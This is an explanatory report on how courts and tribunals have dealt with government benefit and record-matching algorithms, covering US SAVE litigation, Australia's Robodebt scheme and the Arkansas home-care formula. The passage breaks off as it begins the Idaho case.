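# When government agencies deploy AI before or against court rulings

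## What courts can do about a government algorithm, and how the cases are compared

Government agencies use software to calculate benefits, match personal records, select people for fraud checks and recognise faces. People have challenged these systems in the courts of Australia, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. In some cases an agency started using a system before any law clearly allowed it. In others the agency kept using the system during the lawsuit, or after a judge had ruled against it. Higher courts have sometimes sided with the agencies.

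An executive agency is a body that carries out government policy, such as a ministry, a benefits office or a police force. An algorithmic system is software that scores, matches or flags people or cases, or makes decisions about them. It can range from a fixed formula to a machine-learning model, whose rules come from patterns in data.

### Permission in law

An agency needs statutory authority, which means permission for its particular action in a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power. The British rule is much the same. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for civil servants, warns that a department without the legal power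 to do something acts *ultra vires* (beyond its powers), and so unlawfully. Most British government powers come from Acts of Parliament, and a small category comes from the royal prerogative.

Statutes seldom mention specific software, so agency lawyers tend to argue that an older, general power covers the new system, and challengers argue that it does not. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American federal courts interpret the statute themselves in such disputes. They may find the agency's reading persuasive, but they no longer have to defer to it.

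An agency that has the legal power to use an algorithm can still act unlawfully if it skips a public notice that the law requires, reasons irrationally or breaches someone's human rights. What happens next depends on the defect. An agency can often repair a missed procedure and keep using the same system, but one that lacks the legal power usually needs a new law.

This section distinguishes three situations. An agency that uses a system before any law permits it may be acting unlawfully from the first day, but no court has yet ruled on the system, and agencies generally do not need a judge's approval before they start using software. Agencies ordinarily keep using a system while a lawsuit is pending, because filing a lawsuit does not by itself suspend anything. An agency that uses a system after an adverse ruling (a decision by a court or tribunal that a system, or a decision made with it,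 is unlawful) often isn't defying the court, though it appears to be. The ruling may cover only one person, it may not order the agency to stop, or a higher court may have suspended it.

Courts can disagree about whether an agency had authority. SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is an American federal system for checking citizenship and immigration status. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records and let states search for voters in bulk. In June 2026 a federal judge held that the new version broke privacy law. Three months later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), concluded that a 1996 statute had probably authorised the data sharing.

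### From discovery to judgment

In an invented case, a benefits office starts setting disability allowances by a formula, with no new law authorizing the change, and one recipient, Ms Ward, loses $200 a month. The stages of her challenge, described below, follow American federal law. Courts elsewhere go through similar stages, with different names and thresholds.

To challenge the formula, Ward first has to learn that it exists, and her letter may state only the new amount. If nobody outside the office knows of the system, nobody sues. The US Privacy Act is meant to prevent this by requiring an agency that sets up or revises a system of personal records to publish a notice describing it. The agency must also give the public at least 30 days' warning of a new use and a chance to comment. With SAVE, the notices came late. DHS announced the overhaul in a press release in April 2025, opponents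 sued on 30 September, and the formal notices followed in October and November, as Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2025) recounted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. The late notices then helped the government, because the information was now public and the judge saw no continuing harm from its absence that called for urgent relief.

Late discovery does not necessarily prevent a lawsuit. The default American time limit is six years, and the Congressional Research Service explains that it runs from the plaintiff's injury, even if the agency made its decision long before.

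Next, Ward must show standing, which means a personal injury that is traceable to the agency and that a court can remedy. Her missing $200 qualifies. A neighbour who just thinks the formula is unjust has no standing, even with a good legal argument. The injury must also have happened or be about to happen, which makes a planned system hard to challenge. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. California* (2026), a group of states sued over a presidential order to compile lists of adult citizens. The majority held that the order only told officials to take steps that might or might not harm a state. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, thought the danger was already real enough, because the government had suggested that a state's refusal to consider the lists could count as evidence in a prosecution.

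A month later the same court considered SAVE, which was already in use, and one voter was enough for the challenge to proceed. She had become a citizen, but her Social Security record did not show it, and she would probably have had to send in further proof. Together, the two orders mean that challengers in American federal courts may have to wait until a system affects someone. They must also challenge a specific and final agency action, so Ward's lawyers would challenge the decision to adopt the formula rather than the office's general way of working. British judicial review, the procedure for testing whether a public body acted lawfully, covers a wider range of conduct. The Government Legal Department lists policies, guidance and even a failure to act among the things people can challenge.

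A lawsuit can take months or years, so Ward will probably ask for interim relief, a temporary order that stops the formula until the judge decides the case. An American court asks whether she is likely to win, whether she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether the balance of hardship favours her, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment cannot undo. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) held in a case about Navy training that a mere possibility of such harm is not enough.

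The rule exists because courts decide on interim relief before the two sides have had a full chance to gather evidence and argue. A judge who stops a programme at that point may be stopping a lawful one. If the harm can be remedied after the final judgment, it is safer to wait. Ward's case for interim relief therefore depends largely on what the $200 was for. If she has savings, the office can repay her later. But if the money paid for the carer who helps her out of bed, a later payment cannot make up for the months she spent without one.

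The SAVE case shows how hard it can be to persuade a court to suspend a government system. In November 2025 Sooknanan wrote that she doubted the overhaul was lawful, but she still refused to suspend it. The voters feared a chain of events in which a Social Security record was out of date, DHS therefore gave the state a wrong answer, and the state then struck the voter off. The government replied that Social Security data alone never produced a "non-citizen" answer and led instead to a request for more information. The plaintiffs could not name one person whose registration had been harmed. They had evidence that in one Texas county, a quarter of the voters whom officials had identified as ineligible using SAVE had earlier passed a state citizenship check, but nothing tied those errors to the overhaul. On that record, the refusal followed established law. New software is hard to challenge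 in this way because the best evidence of its mistakes tends to come from letting it run.

A challenged system usually keeps running until final judgment. In the SAVE case, that judgment came just under nine months after the lawsuit was filed, even though the judge hurried. By then, states had run tens of millions of voter records through the system, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

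Some cases end without a judgment. If the office drops its formula during Ward's lawsuit, the court may dismiss the case as moot, meaning that no live dispute remains. A defendant normally cannot avoid a ruling just by stopping the challenged conduct after being sued. But according to the Congressional Research Service, some American appeals courts take a government agency's word more readily than a company's, and have dismissed cases even though the agency could in theory bring the policy back.

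### What a judge can order

Suppose that Ward wins. What happens to the formula depends on which order the judge makes.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The judge orders the office to stop applying the formula to Ward and to restore her $200. To get a permanent injunction, she must show, besides illegality, that no other remedy would cure her harm and that the order is in the public interest. The injunction may protect only Ward, in which case the office could obey it and keep cutting every other allowance. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *Trump v. CASA*, that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions to protect people outside the lawsuit, except where the plaintiff could not otherwise get complete relief.

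A declaration is a court's statement that conduct was unlawful, without an order to stop. The judge declares that the office had no power to set allowances by formula. A government that respects the courts will normally act on the declaration. If the office does nothing, Ward has to go back to court and ask for a stronger remedy.

With vacatur, a court cancels an agency action so that it no longer has legal effect. Here the judge cancels the decision to adopt the formula, and the formula no longer applies to any recipient. Ward need only prove that the decision was unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that injunctions traditionally bind people, while vacatur nullifies decisions. In the SAVE case, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Sooknanan (2026) issued a two-page order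 that vacated both agencies' notices and the modified system itself, with no separate command to any official.

The reach of vacatur is in dispute. The US Justice Department argues that judges should not be able to cancel a policy for people who never sued, and that a single trial judge should not hold a veto over the whole executive branch. But courts have done this for decades, and Justice Kavanaugh has argued that some plaintiffs, such as people whom a lax rule fails to protect, would have no remedy if courts could not cancel the rule outright. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never settled the question. At least one lower court has since held that the limit on injunctions does not apply to vacatur, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*. A milder option is remand without vacatur,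 in which judges find the formula unlawful and send it back for repair but leave it in force meanwhile.

A stay is an order that suspends an agency action or a lower court's ruling while a case continues, so it can help either side. Early in the case, a judge could stay the adoption of the formula, which would stop Ward's cut. After she has won, an appeals court could stay her judgment, and the office could resume cutting even though no higher court had reversed the finding against it.

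Contempt is a finding that someone disobeyed a court order, and it can lead to penalties. If the office is under an injunction and still withholds the $200, Ward can ask the judge to hold it in contempt. After a declaration or a vacatur, she would generally need a further order first, because the judge has not yet required the office to do anything.

### Appeals and the agency's own harm

A losing agency can appeal, and in the American federal system it will often ask for a stay at the same time. To get the stay, it must meet a test much like the one Ward faced, showing that it will probably win the appeal and that it will suffer irreparable harm if the ruling stays in force meanwhile. Agencies have found it easier than plaintiffs do to show irreparable harm. In *Trump v. California* the majority counted a court's improper interference with the executive branch's internal work as irreparable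 harm. In the SAVE case it was enough that the government could not use the program it thought best suited to a statutory duty. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had left out the harm to voters, particularly recently naturalised ones whose registrations states might cancel.

The comparison is not quite fair to the majority, which also thought the challengers were probably wrong on the law. A plaintiff with a weak claim would not get interim relief either. Still, Ward must produce evidence of what will happen to her in particular, while an agency can point to the blocked programme.

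A stay can last a long time. The U.S. Supreme Court granted one in the SAVE case on 25 September 2026 that runs until the appeals court has decided and the Supreme Court has either declined to hear the case or ruled on it.

### Tribunals

Ward might never go to court. In many countries she would first go to a tribunal, a body that reviews individual government decisions. Tribunals are usually cheaper and less formal than courts, and many can reconsider the facts and replace the agency's decision with their own. A court on judicial review has a narrower role. Such a claim is not an appeal, as the law publisher ICLR explains in its entry *judicial review*. The court asks whether the authority had the power to act, followed the procedure, and behaved rationally and fairly.

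A tribunal's ruling usually binds only the case before it. If Ward wins there, the office pays her but still applies the formula to the next recipient, who has to appeal separately. When people are too ill, busy or trusting to appeal, their payments stay reduced. If the office thinks the tribunal misread the law, it can take the question to a court. It can also pay Ward without challenging the ruling and keep using the formula, in which case no court considers the formula. The names "tribunal" and "court" don't always match this division, since Britain's Upper Tribunal hears some judicial review claims itself.

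### The cases and their dates

Each case in the comparison has a documented system, a legal challenge and an outcome traceable in public records. The cases are not a random sample. They leave out systems that nobody discovered or that nobody could afford to challenge, so they cannot show how often courts stop government software in general.

For each case, the comparison records five dates as far as the evidence allows: first use, the lawsuit, the first adverse ruling, the actual halt or change, and any resumption. First use means use on real people or cases, which may come well before or after an announcement. A judge's doubts do not count as an adverse ruling, so the date for SAVE is that of the judgment of 22 June 2026, not the opinion of November 2025. The halt is recorded separately because an agency may stop months after it loses, or before any judge has ruled. Resumption means the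 day the agency starts using the system again, which may be later than the day a higher court permits it.

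## Australia: Robodebt continued after tribunals rejected its debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared people's tax records with the earnings they had reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, and raised debts where the two did not match. From 2016, members of a federal tribunal ruled in hundreds of cases that this method did not prove a debt. The government applied each ruling only to the person who had won it, and kept raising debts in the same way. Its internal documents became public through a royal commission, an official inquiry with power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023.

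### How averaging produced a false debt

Centrelink calculates many benefits fortnight by fortnight, and a person who earns more in a given fortnight receives less. But the tax office's figures covered a whole year or the length of a job. Justice Kyrou (2024) explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the scheme divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had really earned in each, a method called income averaging.

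Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight. This makes no difference for the months she worked, because she claimed no benefits then. But in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, she now appears to have earned A$500 that she didn't report, a total of A$6,500 that she never earned in that period.

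Centrelink would calculate her debt as the benefit she would have lost on that income. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, it would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. The scheme also assumed that an overpayment was the recipient's fault and added a 10 per cent fee, so she would get a demand for A$2,860 despite owing nothing.

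Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year, but few people on benefits do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing on the blog Austaxpolicy, gave the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. Terry Carney (2026) writes in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that fewer than one in ten recipients have stable incomes, according to the government's own data. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had some warning of this in 2014, when its staff compared averaged debts with hand-calculated ones and found that just over 95 per cent differed.

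When Centrelink found a mismatch, it first asked the recipient to explain it. If the person did not answer, or Centrelink found the answer unsatisfactory, it raised a debt and recovered the money from later benefits, from tax refunds or through debt collectors. In earlier years, staff had treated mismatches only as leads, picking out the most suspicious files and often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. The scheme dropped that investigation and left recipients to disprove the figure. As a result, Centrelink went from raising about 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week at the peak.

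### Launch without a change in the law

The Social Security Act allows a form of averaging in certain circumstances. Before Robodebt began in 2015, staff used averaging occasionally, usually when the recipient agreed and other evidence pointed to a regular income, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

In 2014 officials at Human Services proposed making averaged tax data the normal basis for debts. They consulted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. Its in-house lawyers replied that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 another official there advised strongly against the plan. The next month Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a briefing that mentioned the need for new legislation. He told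 the two departments to develop the proposal.

Officials had removed the references to averaging before the proposal reached a Cabinet committee on 25 March 2015. The ministers read instead that Centrelink would not change how it assessed income. They approved the scheme as the main part of a package supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, a figure that Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, takes from the Royal Commission. Nobody amended the Act. Human Services started using the method on 1 July 2015, with staff doing part of the work by hand, and moved it online in 2016.

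Public criticism grew quickly, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the online system, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services then restarted the system. The Royal Commission later found that officials in both departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office and so thwarted one of the best opportunities to end the scheme.

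### Why 424 rulings changed nothing

Bill Shorten, the minister who took over Centrelink after the 2022 election, told Parliament that the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases, according to the transcript in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Kyrou, who also relied on the Royal Commission, gives the number as 431. The difference is minor, but Kyrou's count runs from 2016 to 2022, so it may include decisions made after the scheme had stopped. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 other cases, but those decisions did not consider the statutory provisions that might have made it unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

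These rulings came from the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose decisions, unlike a court's, settled only the case being heard. The tribunal heard social security cases in private, normally with no one from the department present, and did not publish its decisions. A recipient with an identical debt therefore could not find out that someone else had won, and tribunal members could also miss their colleagues' rulings. The department did not tell the tribunal about earlier adverse decisions, although the government's own rules of conduct for litigation required it to.

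Before deciding his first Robodebt case, Terry Carney, a law professor and part-time tribunal member, sent Human Services questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department sent no one, and its written reply did not answer two of his questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. On 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman was still investigating, Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and so could not create a legal debt. It was the first of five such decisions he made.

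Human Services could have appealed Carney's ruling to the tribunal's second tier, where both sides appeared and the tribunal usually published its decision. The case could then have gone to the Federal Court, whose ruling would have governed every debt of the same kind. But the department did not appeal this or any other adverse ruling. Its lawyers advised that it had no ground for appeal because the decisions contained no error of law.

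The department's next steps are hard to reconcile with that advice. If Carney had made no legal error, the department had no legal basis for other debts calculated in the same way. It could more easily treat a ruling as a one-off where the tribunal member had only found insufficient evidence in one case, but Carney had rejected the method itself. The department kept using averaging, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected it. A May 2018 recommendation, which Kyrou quotes, gave a franker reason for not appealing. An appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

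In 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship Robodebt caused by heeding the tribunal or by appealing so that a court could settle the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, *Learning from merits review* (2024), quotes his remark at the start.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that only one case in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, reached the tribunal. This is a share of debts, of which he counts 794,000 among 526,000 people. Dividing the 424 cases by the number of debts gives a similar figure, 0.053 per cent, while dividing them by the number of people gives 0.08 per cent. The 424 leave out another 114 cases in which the tribunal accepted averaging, and adding these brings the share of debts to about 0.07 per cent. None of these percentages include people who asked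 Centrelink to reconsider and gave up when it refused, because nobody was able to count them. Even if the tribunal had decided every case correctly, its decisions would have left more than 99.9 per cent of the debts untouched.

### How officials explained the decision to continue

The most common defence was that Centrelink used averaging only as a last resort, after inviting people to correct the figures. This defence has some merit, since recipients have a duty to report their earnings, the government may recover overpayments, and it would be odd if someone could block a check by ignoring every letter. But in a trial in mid-2015, about 60 per cent of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, so officials knew, or could have known, that averaging would be used often. A missing reply is also not evidence of what a person earned in a given fortnight. The department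 had the power to get that information from employers but had largely stopped doing so.

Officials also called averaging a longstanding practice. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of their evidence, two officials who had worked on the original idea believed that a section of the Act permitted averaging. Neither was a lawyer, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that the method was unlawful. Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, told staff in January 2017 that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal Commission found that statement false.

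Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from February 2016, believed that the Cabinet decision bound him to carry out the scheme. He changed the scheme in 2017, for instance by requiring a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averaged income, but he kept the averaging. The Royal Commission said that the Cabinet decision did not prevent him from looking into the method and taking his concerns to a senior colleague.

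The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that the branch's 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That may well be true, but the department could have noticed that hundreds of decisions rejected the same calculation without reading them all, and Carney had written to the department before he ruled. The more basic problem was that neither department had a system for identifying important rulings and reporting them to senior officials. The Royal Commission found that the department's secretary never learned of the adverse decisions, although the law required the secretary to consider them.

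### Two test cases in 2019

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court. The first, Madeleine Masterton's, ended without a ruling because the department recalculated her debt as zero. Deanna Amato sued a few months later. The department withdrew her debt too, but it had already taken money from her tax refund, and her case continued because she claimed interest on that money.

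As of January 2017, Human Services had not obtained its own legal advice on the scheme's use of averaging. In September 2019, while Amato's case was pending, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. About a week later, on 27 November, Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to, declaring Amato's debt invalid because there was no evidence capable of proving it.

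The government stopped using averaging on its own shortly before the first court ruling against it. The orders in Amato's case covered only her debt and did not require it to stop. Carney still credits the courts with ending the scheme, and he is probably right, since the government stopped only when it was about to lose in public. By then, two years and eight months had passed since Carney's first ruling. Human Services closed the scheme in June 2020. The government also cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

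### Settlements and the corruption inquiry

On 19 November 2019 a group of recipients began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, on behalf of everyone with such a debt. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The recipients had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but their lawyers lacked many of the documents that the Royal Commission later published. In September 2024 two members of the group relied on those documents to seek permission to appeal against the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay more.

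Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to his judgment, the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or around A$4,100 each on average. It had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. His count of 433,000 is lower than Carney's 526,000, and neither of them explains the difference.

The settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million, although A$35 million of it goes to the company that financed the litigation. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment, of A$1,000 or A$1,750, and an individual assessment. People who were close to someone who died can also claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The administrators expect to finish paying in July 2028.

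The reopened case included a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which required the recipients to prove that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that they knew of or ignored the likely harm. Beach thought this claim was stronger for the years from 2017 onwards, when the problems had become obvious. But he was only deciding whether the settlement was fair, so his remarks are not a verdict on any official. Amato's case had also ended by agreement, and no court ever ruled, after a contested hearing, on Robodebt's use of averaging.

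The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Campbell.

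The commission decided these questions on the balance of probabilities. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence would not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It investigated particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 rather than the whole scheme, and neither finding of corruption concerns the decision not to appeal the tribunal's rulings.

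### What changed at the tribunal

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that a new tribunal publish first-level social security decisions with significant legal conclusions. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. It must publish decisions that its president considers significant for the law or for government policy, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The president must tell ministers and agencies about recurring faults, and can send an important case to a senior panel. Members who are not judges must take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases, though these decisions do not bind other members as a court's would. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that lost its funding in the same 2015–16 budget that introduced Robodebt.

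Kyrou would like to think that with these powers the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017, though he conceded that the department might have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. Carney is more doubtful. He thinks the changes have helped people who appeal a good deal, but that a tribunal can notice a recurring fault only if enough people appeal.

The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of what it counted as the Royal Commission's recommendations. It rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. That secrecy had helped to hide how Robodebt worked. A privacy amendment that takes effect on 10 December 2026 may require agencies to disclose that they use automated decisions, though not how the software reaches them.

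A dispute over a different calculation was an early test of the reforms. For years Centrelink had assigned some wages to the wrong benefit fortnight when a pay period overlapped two fortnights. The old tribunal held this unlawful in August 2024. In October the Department of Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own reading of the law rather than the tribunal's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted this with some concern. The department's response resembled what happened in 2017, but this time the ruling was public and the department had suspended debt recovery. The new tribunal formally reported the problem, but the revived council declined to hold an inquiry. The case also reached the Full Federal Court, which confirmed that the practice had been unlawful until an amendment in 2020. The High Court agreed in November 2025 to hear a further appeal.

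### The jobseeker cancellations

The results were less encouraging in the system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. Parliament had changed the law so that an official had to consider a person's circumstances before imposing certain penalties, but nobody updated the software, which kept applying them automatically. According to Carney, the Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the government was running the system contrary to law. The government had also failed for three years to introduce digital protections that the law required.

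Permanent losses of benefit were rare, at about 50 a quarter, but suspensions were common. In one quarter the consultancy Deloitte counted 194,670 people with a suspended payment, about 30 per cent of everyone subject to the requirements. Even a short suspension can be disastrous for someone with no savings, as the Ombudsman pointed out, and back payment does not undo a missed rent payment. Deloitte could not confirm that any part of the system complied with the law.

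The software also miscounted a deadline. People who lost contact with their employment service had 28 days from the first notice to get back in touch before their payments could be cancelled, but the system counted from the missed contact. The welfare rights group Economic Justice Australia estimated that this had put around 310,000 people at risk of cancellation. In a second report in December 2025, the Ombudsman found that people did not know enough about the basis of decisions or how to challenge them.

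The responsible department paused the cancellations that depended on the 28-day deadline, without waiting for a court order, and planned to restart some of the paused functions from 26 October 2026. By pausing them, it behaved better than Human Services had in 2017. But the unlawful penalties went back to April 2022, and the new tribunal had not detected them despite its powers to report recurring faults.

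## Arkansas and Idaho: courts and the formulas that set home care

The Australian tribunal could rule only for one person at a time, but judges in two American states ruled for everyone in a programme. An Arkansas judge banned a home-care formula across the state in May 2018, then lifted the ban less than five months later, once the agency had adopted the formula properly. In Idaho, a federal judge held a similar formula unconstitutional in 2016, and ten years later the state still had no replacement. Both formulas were part of Medicaid, the health programme that the federal government and the states fund together for people with low incomes or disabilities.

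### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

The Arkansas programme pays for attendants who help people at home with daily tasks such as dressing and bathing. Participants are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Before 2016, nurses assessed them and used their own judgment to set the weekly hours. The maximum was about 48 hours in the programme for older people and 56 in the one for younger adults, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, which later sued the state.

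In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services merged the two programmes into one, ARChoices, which served about 8,800 people. The department still assessed people with a questionnaire, but software now decided their hours by sorting them into "resource utilization groups" based on their diagnoses and answers. Each group had a fixed allotment. In *Court ordered information*, the department explains that federal officials approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The argument for such a tool is that without one, different nurses might give different hours to people with the same needs.

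But with fixed groups, a small difference in answers can change a person's hours a great deal. According to Legal Aid figures reported in the state's main newspaper (Andy Davis, 2018, *Judge: End care-hours setup*), by November 2016 one person had qualified for 81 hours a week and 158 people for 46, while everyone else assessed had received 37 or fewer. If a changed answer moved someone down from the 46-hour group, that person lost at least nine hours a week, and the nurse could not add any back. The formula cut hours for 47 per cent of people assessed by May 2016, raised them for 43 per cent and left them the same for the rest.

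Seven recipients sued on 26 January 2017. The formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described going without food, sitting in soiled clothing and facing a higher risk of falls, among other effects, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. On 7 February, Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court temporarily barred the department from reducing their hours.

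The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order in November 2017, agreeing that money could not repair this kind of harm. But the order protected only the seven plaintiffs, and the department kept using the formula for everyone else until May 2018.

### Six weeks in 2018

On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled that the department had adopted the formula unlawfully. State law required at least 30 days' public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment. The department's notice about ARChoices did not mention the new way of setting hours, and a letter had told participants that they would keep getting "the same services". Griffen permanently barred the department from using the formula unless it was "properly promulgated", meaning adopted by the correct procedure. The same day, the department announced that it would seek an emergency rule.

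An emergency rule needs no public notice, but the agency must state in writing that public health, safety or welfare is in imminent peril, or that federal law requires quick action. State lawmakers must approve the rule, and it can last up to 120 days. On 17 May the department presented an emergency rule containing the same formula to a legislative subcommittee, which approved it. The rule took effect on 18 May, and the department notified the court that it was complying with the ban. Legal Aid asked Griffen that day to suspend the rule and hold the department in contempt.

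Griffen suspended the rule on 21 May, three days after it took effect, and heard the department's witnesses on 23 May. Rose Naff, who had signed the statement of emergency, testified that she knew of no facts establishing a peril and that the state would not lose federal money for people already in the programme. Mark White, a deputy director, knew of no request to federal officials to use a different tool. Griffen found the department in contempt and called its justification "a manufactured emergency" (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*).

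Griffen imposed the sanctions on 25 June. He ordered the department to publish how many people its nurses had assessed each month before 2016 and how many it had failed to reassess since February 2017. He also ordered it to give Legal Aid the names of people it had not reassessed, and he referred White and two of the department's lawyers to the state's committee on professional conduct. He did not impose a fine. The department said it would comply, according to the Associated Press (2018), and it put the figures on its website.

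### The cost of the ban

With the formula banned, the department stopped enrolling people who had applied to ARChoices for help staying out of a nursing home. It also stopped the annual assessments of those already enrolled. By 11 June it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue assessments. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported that the backlog had grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 assessments when the ban ended in October.

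Legal Aid blamed the department for the freeze. Its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, argued that nurses could set the hours, as they had before 2016. The department replied that its agreement with the federal government did not allow this, and in mid-June it produced some support, an email from a federal Medicaid official, George Failla. He wrote that his agency had approved no alternative to the formula and would not approve one that relied on professional discretion. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, De Liban said that Failla was answering a short and slanted letter from the state and that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. De Liban pointed out that before 2016 the department had assessed people with an electronic tool and still let nurses use their discretion over the hours.

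Failla's email makes the department's position look more reasonable than it did at the May hearing. But the department had been defending the formula in court for more than a year before it asked the question, and it asked only after Griffen found it in contempt. It also lost time on the permanent rule. It had planned to publish a proposal in late May but dropped the plan because of Griffen's remarks at the hearing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula*. On 11 June it asked Griffen whether it could start again.

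### Had the department obeyed?

The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by a 5–2 vote in April 2019. Justice Shawn Womack wrote for the majority that nobody can be in contempt of a command that a court only implied. Griffen's order allowed the department to use the formula once it was "properly promulgated", and emergency rulemaking is one of the procedures state law provides. The department had explained the emergency in writing, and lawmakers had accepted the explanation. In the majority's view, Griffen's disagreement with those reasons was no basis for contempt.

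Chief Justice Kemp dissented in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019). He thought the majority had focused on whether the department followed the emergency procedure, when the more important question was whether it should have used that procedure at all. Griffen had banned the formula because the public had no notice of it, and the department responded by adopting the same formula through a procedure that required no notice. Kemp also stressed that the department's own witnesses could not identify the peril meant to justify the emergency rule. He concluded that the department had deliberately disobeyed Griffen's order.

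The majority has the better argument about the order's wording. Griffen's May order did not spell out that the department must first give public notice and take comments. He said so only in the June order, after the department had acted, and the majority had particular reason to want a clear command because it classed the sanctions as punishment. But under its reading, an agency that loses because it skipped public notice can cite the resulting ban as an emergency and, if lawmakers agree, keep using the system for up to four months without notice. The majority did not examine whether the emergency was real, and it dismissed the dispute over the suspension of the emergency rule as moot.

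By then the ruling made no difference to anyone's care. The department had taken public comments, held five hearings around the state and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen had lifted the ban on 8 October 2018. In December lawmakers approved a different method for awarding hours, which replaced the formula in January 2019.

By April, Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people the department had removed from the programme under the new method. The new assessment had rated their needs as either too extensive for home care or not extensive enough. Thirty is a small share of 8,800, but the count includes only people who contacted Legal Aid and excludes anyone who stayed in the programme with fewer hours.

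### Idaho's secret budgets

Idaho's formula sets an annual dollar budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who lives at home or in the community rather than in an institution. About 3,600 people were in the programme when the litigation became a class action. An assessor visits each person, usually interviews a relative or guardian as well, and ticks boxes on a form. Toileting, for instance, has four levels, from "independent" to "total support". The software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer.

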